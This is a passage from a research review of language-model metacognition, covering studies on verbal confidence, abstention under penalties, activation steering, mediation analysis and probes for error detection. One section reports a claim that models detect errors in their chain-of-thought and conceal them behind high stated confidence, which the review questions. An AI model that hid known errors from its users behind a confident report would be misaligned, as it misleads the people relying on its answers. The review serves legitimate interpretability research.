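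The payoffs make the comparison even harder. A right answer earned full credit if the model answered directly and half credit if it used a hint, while declining earned a quarter. Since a hint could never earn more than half, answering directly was the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right was above half. Some questions were very easy (one asked for the chemical formula of water). Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies that it got about 65 of its 71 direct answers right. Even if it had used hints to correct all six mistakes, its score would have risen only to about 0.95. Answering nearly everything directly was therefore close to the best policy, so doing so is weak evidence about whether Sonnet can regulate its effort when it needs to. A fairer test would offer both choices on the same hard questions with the same payoffs.

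### Which signal the choice follows

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a design closer to Koriat and Goldsmith's. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a choice would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know". All eight models, tested on up to four sets of questions, abstained more often when they were wrong, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. This supports Cacioli's general finding with a separate method, and suggests that deltas above 30 points are unusual.

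Because the design measures confidence separately from the choice, it can also show how well confidence predicts the choice. The model's verbal confidence predicted its later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted choice and correctness about equally well.

The result for verbal confidence resembles the one for Koriat and Goldsmith's students, whose ratings also tracked their choices more closely than the correctness of their answers. This could simply be because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict the choice almost perfectly, even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this in four models that answer without written reasoning by statistically removing everything their verbal confidence shared with their token probabilities.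 If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise, but it still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, or about chance.

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. If so, close agreement between a model's stated confidence and its behaviour is weaker evidence of good metacognition than it seems, since both may reflect the same disposition. The argument depends on token probabilities capturing nearly all the information that verbal confidence carries about correctness. That is reasonable for these four models but doubtful for reasoning models, where verbal confidence was sometimes the better predictor of correctness. Correlations also cannot show that either signal causes the model's choice. *Causal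 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) addresses this question by experiment.

### When mistakes become more expensive

Koriat and Goldsmith's students withheld more answers when the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times as large. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models make the same adjustment. Their prompt set a score of one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of λ, up to 100 points, for a wrong answer. By the same calculation as for the students, the best confidence threshold for answering rises from 50% when the penalty is 1 to 99% when it is 100.

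As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but their abstention rate also stayed about the same and was low even on very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Kumaran's models, by contrast, abstained on anywhere from 4% to 83% of questions with no stated penalty. Those models were shown a finished answer, and the standard prompt included a cautionary clause, so the way an experimenter poses the choice may matter more than the stakes.

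Wang and colleagues then made the choice for the model by applying the best threshold to its stated confidence. This corrects the control but leaves the monitoring unchanged, so it shows roughly how much each contributes to the poor performance. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, for penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty.

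| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own choices | Score with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. The improvement in every row supports the claim that they fail to act on it. The claim that the information is useful is less well supported, because declining every question would have scored zero, better than any of the ten models tested achieved even with the best threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the loss remains after the correction, so its main problem on these questions was overconfidence. For GPT-5-nano, almost the whole loss disappears, but its ratings were so low that the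 threshold must have made it decline nearly everything. Declining nearly everything is the right policy on questions it mostly can't answer, but requires very little knowledge of which ones it can.

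## Does confidence cause abstention? Experiments that change the signal or the threshold

A model that abstains when its confidence is low may be acting on that confidence, or something else, such as an unfamiliar topic, may lower its confidence and separately make it abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out which by steering a model's activations towards higher or lower confidence. They also changed the threshold by telling models how confident to be before answering.

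They model the decision in two stages. First, the language model forms an answer and a level of confidence, C. Then it compares C with a threshold, T, and abstains with probability

P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The constant τ determines how sharply the abstention rate changes as confidence crosses the threshold T. If T is 70% and τ is 10 percentage points, the model abstains 50% of the time when its confidence is 70%, 27% of the time at 80%, and 12% at 90%.

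Kumaran and colleagues present the two stages as a functional description and make no claim about how a transformer implements them. They also accept that C may be a direct by-product of choosing the answer, so even a perfect fit can't show that there is a separate meta level.

### Abstaining without a stated threshold

In Phase 1, four models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The main measure of confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, adjusted with a temperature so that average confidence roughly matched accuracy. The models also rated their confidence verbally in a separate call.

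Phase 2 repeated the questions and added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Confidence at which abstaining is as likely as answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
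| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

(The fourth column follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper itself gives slightly higher figures, which don't match those shares.)

The thresholds in the last column come from a curve fitted to the models' choices, not from instructions, and the GPT-4o figure depends on which other predictors the fit includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the fitted probability that GPT-4o abstains is σ(2.746 − 4.871C), where C is confidence between 0 and 1. This gives an abstention rate of 78% at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% at 0.9. The rate is 50% at a confidence of 2.746/4.871, or 56%, instead of the 77% in the last column.

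The threshold also depends on the prompt. In Kumaran's follow-up study, models decide whether to show an answer they have already given. Removing the cautionary wording from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate from 72.2% to 34.6%.

Phase 1 confidence was a much better predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions than the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, or a ten-number summary of its topic and wording. The difficulty control is good because it measures how often GPT-4o itself answered the question correctly in 20 runs with shuffled options. Confidence therefore predicts abstention beyond a general sense of which questions are hard. The control for topic and wording is weaker because the ten numbers capture only 23% of the variation in the representations they summarise.

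Still, GPT-4o's choices follow its confidence only loosely. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of about 0.75. Assuming that confidence is normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, GPT-4o would have been about 80% accurate if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident. Its actual accuracy was 69.1%, so it missed most of the benefit that its confidence signal could have provided when choosing which questions to answer.

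### Steering Gemma

Phase 3 required access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues ran it only on Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available, and calculated a margin for each:

m = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining.

The vector was the average activation at the last token of the prompt over 25 questions with a large margin, minus the average over 25 questions with a small margin. Using only correct answers kept the vector from simply encoding whether Gemma was right. The two groups were also balanced so that the vector would not favour a particular option number.

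They then added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0% (both averaged over layers 30 to 40).

Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering, which implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right. The questions that Gemma answered only when steered towards confidence were therefore just slightly harder for it than the rest. Steering changed how often Gemma answered far more than it changed the accuracy of its answers.

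### The mediation analysis

The vector could have reduced abstention by raising confidence or by changing how Gemma responds to a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to separate these two effects.

The first intermediate variable is the *confidence shift*, which is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. If steering lowers the best answer's probability from 0.37 to 0.30 and raises the probability of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.33, the confidence shift is −0.07 − 0.08 = −0.15.

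The second is the *policy shift*, the change in how often the model abstains at a given probability of its best answer. To measure it, they fitted one curve relating this probability to abstention without steering and another with steering. If, at a probability of 0.37, the abstention rate is 28% on the first curve and 33% on the second, the policy shift is 5 percentage points.

Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. The effect through the confidence shift was 0.55, equal to 67% of the total effect. The effect through the policy shift was 0.22 (26%), and a direct effect of 0.32 (39%) remained. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the separate effects on log-odds don't add up exactly to the total, so the 67% is not a share of a fixed total.

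A more serious problem is that the confidence shift is hardly separate from the outcome. Gemma abstained whenever abstaining was the most probable option, that is, whenever the margin was negative, and the confidence shift is the change in that margin. In the example, the margin falls from 0.12 to −0.03, so Gemma must abstain. The analysis would therefore attribute a large part of the effect of almost any intervention that works to "confidence", even if the intervention only makes the abstain option more attractive.

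In Phase 4, where the prompt states a threshold, GPT-4o's confidence measured under that prompt had a correlation of −0.91 with whether it abstained. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this confidence already reflects the decision to answer or abstain, rather than the belief behind it. The same may well be true of confidence measured in Phase 3, where the abstain option was also present.

### Confidence, or the abstain option itself?

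The steering vector has a related weakness. The two groups of questions used to build it differed in the best answer's average probability (0.64 versus 0.29), but also in the probability of abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). The vector may therefore partly encode "choose option 5", the abstain option. Kumaran and colleagues built it this way to capture the representation of confidence that is active while the model decides whether to abstain.

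A much cruder intervention, adding a fixed amount to the abstain option's score, could produce similar results. Abstention would rise first on questions with a small margin, so accuracy on the remaining answers would probably improve a little. The best answer's probability would fall as the probability of abstaining rose, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The crude intervention would therefore also produce a negative correlation between these two changes, like the correlation of −0.89 that Kumaran and colleagues found and took as a sign that steering moves confidence from one option to the other.

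*Dr. No* (2026) steers models that process images and text towards abstaining, and it includes the kind of comparison that is needed, a baseline that adds a fixed number to the abstain option's score. One could also measure the best answer's share of the probability given to real answers. If the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, this share is 0.37/0.75, or 49%. Boosting the abstain option leaves the share unchanged, but a real loss of confidence should lower it.

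There is evidence that steering can work through the output in this way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a direction associated with refusal into simpler features. One of them promotes the word "As", with which the model's refusals open, and this feature carries the causal effect. It was also active on 49% of the wrong answers that the model gave without refusing, so it isn't a clean sign of refusal. (The paper tested only this feature causally, so others may matter too.)

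Kumaran's follow-up study addresses much of the objection. It used a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, and built two vectors from activations recorded just after an answer, using prompts that did not mention abstaining. One vector came from the difference between answers with high and low verbal confidence, and the other from the difference between answers with high and low probability. Kumaran then removed what the two vectors shared from each, and added the remainder at the point where the model decides whether to show its answer or abstain.

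Both vectors changed how often the model abstained. They can't have encoded the abstain option, because it didn't exist when the activations were recorded. This result is better evidence that confidence plays a causal role than the original steering result, although it comes from the same lead author and company and so isn't an independent replication.

Steering with the verbal-confidence vector towards low confidence clearly raised abstention. Steering towards high confidence lowered it only a little, perhaps because the model abstained on just 15% of questions to begin with. Relative to the size of the activations, the steering was twice as strong as the maximum in the first study. Any strong disturbance might make the choice between answering and abstaining more random, which would move abstention from 15% towards 50%, so a random vector of the same size would be a useful control. The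 small reduction under high-confidence steering is some evidence against this explanation, since a disturbance alone should not reduce abstention.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a different signal that affects refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they identified directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as a person's or a film's. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't know.

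Ferrando and colleagues found that the recognition directions both influence whether the model answers and disrupt the later attention steps that normally carry facts about the named thing to the end of the prompt. Steering towards "unknown" may therefore interfere with retrieving the answer as well as with judging that it is available. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the intervention changes both the object level and the monitoring, and either change could cause the refusal.

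### Giving the model a threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told models to choose an answer, silently rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, they were to ask another model for help, which counted as abstaining. The threshold went from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. A model that is 80% confident and follows the instruction exactly should answer at thresholds below 80 and abstain at higher ones.

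Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices and calculated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain:

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, T₅₀ is 144 − 97.6, or about 46. With a stated threshold of 60, GPT-4o should answer, but on the fitted curve it abstains 61% of the time. Even with a threshold of 0, it abstains 18% of the time. At a confidence of 50%, T₅₀ is below zero, so the model abstains more than half the time at any threshold. Because the multiplier is 1.80, a one-point change in confidence affects the model's choices almost twice as much as a one-point change in the threshold.

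A model that weighted the two equally would have a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0:

| Model | Multiplier | Constant | T₅₀ at 80% confidence, as published | T₅₀ at 80% confidence, average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | About 43 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | About 70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | About 96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 53.5 | About 62 |

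The fitted curves also include a term for the question's difficulty. The published values of T₅₀ leave it out, which amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o never gets right. The last column adds the term back for a question of average difficulty. This changes T₅₀ only slightly for GPT-4o and Qwen but a lot for DeepSeek, which Kumaran and colleagues single out as close to the ideal. On such a question, DeepSeek with a confidence of 80% would be about as likely to answer as to abstain when told to answer only if its confidence is above 96%. At 80% confidence, it is therefore too willing to answer, while the other three models are too cautious.

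Phase 4 provides strong evidence that instructions affect control, because the experimenters set the threshold and abstention rose with it. However, each ten-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one percentage point.

The result also depends on the prompt. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100. That is a reasonable way to test whether Gemma can follow a threshold, but it doesn't show that Gemma usually will.

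This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose. Their prompts gave the penalties, so a model had to work out the appropriate threshold itself, whereas the Phase 4 prompt gave the threshold. Although the two studies used different models and questions, together they suggest that a model may be able to apply a threshold but not choose a sensible one. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study did both, though imperfectly.

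### Accurate signals and influential signals

Kumaran and colleagues found that a confidence signal's accuracy, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't always match its influence on what the model does. The table shows how well each measure of confidence separated right from wrong answers in Phase 1 and how well it predicted abstention in Phase 2. The second comparison uses pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a statistical model with no predictive value and would be 1 for a perfect one. Every fit includes the controls for difficulty, Wikipedia matches and wording.

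| Model | AUROC for correctness: answer probability | AUROC for correctness: verbal | Fit to abstention: answer probability | Fit to abstention: verbal | Fit to abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

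In all four models, verbal confidence and answer probability together predicted abstention better than either did alone, so verbal confidence is not just a noisier version of answer probability. The clearest case is Gemma, whose verbal confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers but predicted abstention better than answer probability did.

Verbal confidence can predict abstention without predicting correctness, because confidence and abstention can share a cause that is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a model becomes cautious whenever a question mentions a medicine, although it answers such questions as well as any others. The caution lowers its verbal confidence and makes it abstain more. Kumaran's later interpretation, that verbal confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, fits this pattern.

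Kumaran and colleagues prefer to interpret the model's verbal confidence as second-order confidence, because the model gives its rating in a separate call that includes its own answer. They acknowledge that their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A second evaluation should ideally add information about whether the answer is right, but verbal confidence helped predict abstention and was worse at predicting correctness.

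Finding a more accurate signal is therefore not enough to improve abstention, because the model may be acting on a different one. Steering a signal can show that it affects behaviour, but not that it is accurate.

The two confidence measures together leave much of the abstention unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1, when it had no option to abstain. After they removed everything the two measures could predict, the probe still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for question difficulty, wording and the full set of answer probabilities hardly reduced this. A probe for correctness at the same position did not help predict abstention. Gemma's activations therefore contain something else related to its decision to abstain, but Kumaran and colleagues don't yet know what it represents.

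## Is there an evaluation separate from the answering signal? Evidence from activations

A model asked for its confidence may work out a rating at that point, or it may report a judgment it formed as soon as it finished answering. Only a judgment formed before the request could guide the model's next step without prompting. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) call these two possibilities just-in-time computation and cached retrieval, and try to distinguish them by intervening on activations.

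The main model was Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contains a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, which is called the *post-answer token*. It ends with instructions to pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, after which Gemma writes its rating. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the activations at the post-answer token can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request for a rating.

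If Gemma stores its confidence at the post-answer token, changing the activations there should change the rating. The intervention should also work at lower layers at that token than at the final colon, because the information has to move from the token to the colon. If Gemma instead computes its confidence on request, the post-answer token holds no rating to change.

### Five interventions at the post-answer token

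| Intervention | Procedure | Effect at the post-answer token | Effect at the next token (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a vector for high or low confidence | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 21–25 | None |
| Patching | Replace the answer with averages, then restore one activation | Recovers 24% of the lost confidence, at layer 25 | None |
| Ablation | Replace one activation with its average | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | None |
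| Swapping | Insert the activation from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | None |
| Attention blocking | Stop the final colon from attending to the token | About 21% of ratings change, at layers 30–36 | About 10% change |

Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30–35, which are later than the best layers for the post-answer token, as the storage hypothesis predicts. Steering had no effect at the first token of the answer or at an earlier colon in the instructions. The stronger steering pushed activations slightly outside their normal range, but it did the same at the control token, where the ratings didn't change.

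Swapping is the most informative of the five because it tests whether the post-answer token holds only the content of the answer, which later tokens then evaluate. Suppose Gemma gives a high confidence rating to its answer that Canberra is Australia's capital and a low one to its answer about where a minor poet was born. If the token held only content, inserting its activation from the Canberra question into the poet question should disrupt the poet rating rather than raise it. In the experiment, activations from high-confidence questions raised low ratings, and those from low-confidence questions lowered high ratings. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect.

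The blocking results are less clear because they depend on the prompt. The 21% in the table comes from a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. With the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the post-answer token had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information reached the colon indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

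The model may also compute part of its rating only when asked for it. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and blocking all except the post-answer token still changed 40%. The stored signal therefore carries much of the information, but later tokens seem to get some of it directly from the answer. The paper describes storage as the dominant route, not the only one. The 24% recovery from patching shows that the storage route exists but is too small to show that it dominates.

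The results support the claim that an evaluation exists before the request for a rating, but they don't show that Gemma evaluates its answers spontaneously. The prompt begins by introducing an answer that Gemma gave earlier, which suggests that a review will follow. Rereading an answer also produces the same activations as writing it only if all the preceding text is the same, and here it was different.

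The pattern also appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked but ablating the post-answer token had no effect. A probe could decode similar information from the end of the written reasoning, so the information at the final colon probably had another source.

### Is the stored signal more than answer probability?

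On a first-order account, verbal confidence should follow the probabilities that selected the answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, such as the average over the answer's tokens and the lowest single value. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's verbal confidence, and activations at the token after the answer explained a further 38%. Activations at the token just before the answer select its first word, but intervening on them had no effect on the confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence is second-order.

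This result is weaker than it looks because explaining verbal confidence is not the same as explaining correctness. Average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.75) than verbal confidence did (0.71). Part of the additional 38% could reflect general caution, or the readiness to commit that Kumaran's later study found in verbal confidence. The six summaries also describe only one wording of one answer, so they omit the answer's total probability across all its wordings and the probabilities of rival answers. A first-order system could use both.

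Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model remains a rival too, since Gemma has done more processing by the time it reaches the post-answer token.

### Which errors the model flags

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the signal at the post-answer token also supports error detection. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions with greedy decoding and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. In a last prompt, they showed it the answer and the verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

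Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

On open-ended questions, a first-order system could also flag some of its errors, but these should be the wrong answers with the lowest probability. Among Gemma's wrong answers, answer probability didn't predict which ones it would flag (AUROC 0.48), while verbal confidence did (0.74). An appendix table gives 0.53 and 0.70, which support the same conclusion. This result is better evidence against a simple threshold on answer probability than the fact that Gemma flags errors.

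The 0.74 doesn't show that the evaluation is accurate, however. Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so it measures agreement between two of Gemma's reports about the same answer, which a shared bias would also produce. The evidence of accuracy is that 32% of wrong answers were flagged, compared with 2% of right ones.

Gemma had more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers than those from other sources. On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own, compared with 31% of plausible ones written by GPT-4o, 11% of easier ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar when models judged answers from smaller models.

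Accuracy may have improved partly because the first prompt forbade reasoning and the last one did not; Gemma's second answers often contained some. The last prompt also showed Gemma its own verdict, so Gemma might have changed an answer it had judged wrong merely to be consistent. Showing Gemma the opposite verdict on some questions would reveal how much of the 97% comes from the displayed verdict and how much from Gemma's underlying evaluation.

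The evaluation seems to exist before the verdict. A probe on the post-answer token at layer 30 predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, before the prompt had asked for one. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for verbal confidence and answer probability combined. The probe also helped predict which errors Gemma would change after accepting them.

### Sufficient for error detection, but not necessary

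To test whether Gemma uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced sensitivity to errors (d′) from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring the post-answer token at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss, and restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

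Replacing the post-answer token's activation with an average in an otherwise normal run had almost no effect, changing d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer. The signal is therefore sufficient for most error detection in a damaged run but not necessary in a normal one. This seems to be because the last answer token carries the same information. At layer 27, replacing only the last answer token's activation left d′ at 0.82, while replacing both tokens' activations lowered it to 0.31.

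This kind of redundancy is common in neural networks, so a null result from ablation doesn't show that a component is unused. It also makes the evaluation harder to isolate. The last answer token carries both the answer and any judgment of it, so an experimenter can't remove one without the other.

The 74% recovery has a similar weakness. The question was still intact in the damaged runs, so the restored activation might have supplied the missing answer, which the model then evaluated at later tokens. The swapping experiment counts against this explanation for verbal confidence, but the error-detection study has no equivalent experiment for the yes-or-no verdict. The two studies also share a lead author and a company, so they don't replicate each other independently. In the second study, Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with about 70% recovery.

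### Predicting which errors the model can fix

If a language model knew that a second attempt would succeed, that would be stronger evidence that its meta level contains a model of the object level than if it knew only that its answer was wrong.

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. Neither its verbal confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which of the new answers were right, but the probe at the post-answer token did so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61.

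The probe scored much higher, 0.81 to 0.86, when the wrong answers came from GPT-4o. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly on its first attempt, so the probe only had to detect which questions Gemma could answer. The same signal may explain part of the 0.61. The paper controls for how reliably Gemma can retrieve each answer, but judging by the high scores in that analysis, it seems to cover all the questions and not just the 856 difficult cases. For Qwen, the score on its own errors was 0.68. Gemma's score was 0.86 on a task where the model labels the relation between two sentences, but a correct revision is much easier there because there are only three labels to choose from.

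### A check that runs before the result is ready

An evaluation can be worse because it is separate from the answering process. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the solutions were valid. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers, and all four models could compute every sum correctly.

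The models could usually detect an error when the solution contradicted itself, as in "6 + 7 = 15, so Tom has 13 pens". The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in about 60% of pairs, and the best model did so in 99%. When the wrong number appeared in both places ("6 + 7 = 15, so Tom has 15 pens"), Qwen's score fell to 12%. It called the solution valid even though it could have computed 13.

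The models were comparing the two written numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that respond when the digits match, which they call consistency heads. They took the activations of six such heads from a prompt with a contradiction and patched them into a prompt with a consistent error. The model then detected far more of the errors, while patching six other heads didn't have this effect.

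The problem seems to be timing. The comparison happens in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers. Since information moves only upwards, the sum arrives too late to be used in the comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the missing connection by copying the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Detection of consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and detection of the other errors did not fall much.

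The experiment used small models, single-digit addition and errors that the researchers inserted, and their method for finding the relevant connections is approximate. The repair is still strong evidence for their explanation, because it supplied the information they said was missing and the behaviour changed as predicted. A model that wrote out its own sum before checking would get the same information to its lower layers through those tokens.

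### Information that a probe can read and the model doesn't use

A probe can find a pattern that later layers don't use, or that they use for some other purpose. In *The Validation Gap*, for example, the correct sum was readable in the higher layers while the model endorsed the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong value from a set of candidates, a probe on the final layer still identified the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

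A probe for correctness may also detect something other than an evaluation of the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a program would work from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Since there was no answer yet to evaluate, this signal can only be a forecast, and much of it could reflect the difficulty of the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations add information beyond question difficulty, answer length and token confidence. Early in the reasoning, they added little when comparing answers across different questions. They could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

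In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that models detect errors in their reasoning and conceal them. Their probe predicted whether a written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong solutions, where it averaged 4.55 out of 5, and right ones, where it averaged 4.87. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step, before any error had appeared in the text.

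An early signal is better evidence of a forecast than of a detected error. In three of four models, wrong solutions scored noticeably worse than right solutions to the same problem. But when the probe was used to choose the best of 12 solutions to a problem, it did little or no better than random choice. It picked a right solution 62% of the time for one model and 70% for another, compared with 56% and 72% for random choice. Majority voting reached 75% for both. A probe that captured much information about individual solutions should have clearly beaten random choice.

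Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations, and accuracy rose by at most 4 points. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. This conclusion is too broad, because they tested only whether changing the signal could repair the reasoning. The signal may still affect what the model does about its errors, such as whether it starts again, and a better test of a monitoring signal is whether changing it alters that behavior. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Steering along the correctness direction didn't reliably improve the code, and steering the opposite way made it worse.

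### Why the angle between two probes settles little

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) infer from the weights of two probes that a model probably keeps confidence and correctness in separate subspaces. They trained one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and the other to predict the confidence it states. The cosine between the two sets of weights was below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

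A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·h. Two probes can have very different weights and still give the same output. Their agreement is

corr(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ describes how the activations vary together. Suppose two of the numbers in h are always equal. One probe reads only the first and the other reads only the second. The cosine between their weights is 0, but their outputs are identical.

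The same example shows why removing a direction is weak evidence for two separate representations. The network stores one signal twice, so if a researcher deletes the first number, the first probe fails and the second still works perfectly. Likewise, if deleting an "error" direction leaves a model's answers unchanged, the answering process may be using another copy of the same signal. Gemma's two interchangeable tokens are a real case of duplicate storage, though the copies are at different positions rather than within one vector.

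The error-detection study also shows that a small cosine between two probes' weights doesn't prove that the probes detect unrelated signals. A probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on sentence pairs predicted its verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93, although its cosine with the trivia probe was only 0.13. The trivia probe predicted the sentence-pair verdicts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Yet Kumaran and colleagues treat a cosine of 0.007 between the verdict probe and a probe for general knowledge of the question as confirmation that the verdict isn't a proxy for difficulty. Their regressions that control for such knowledge are better evidence.

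Miao and Ungar's result changes with the method as well. When they compared average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same response. Their steering experiments are more informative than the cosines. On trivia questions, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 48% to as low as 18% or as high as 88% when the model only rated its confidence. When it also had to answer, stronger steering of its confidence reduced its accuracy too, so confidence and accuracy were not independent in that setting.

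### Which kinds of separability the evidence supports

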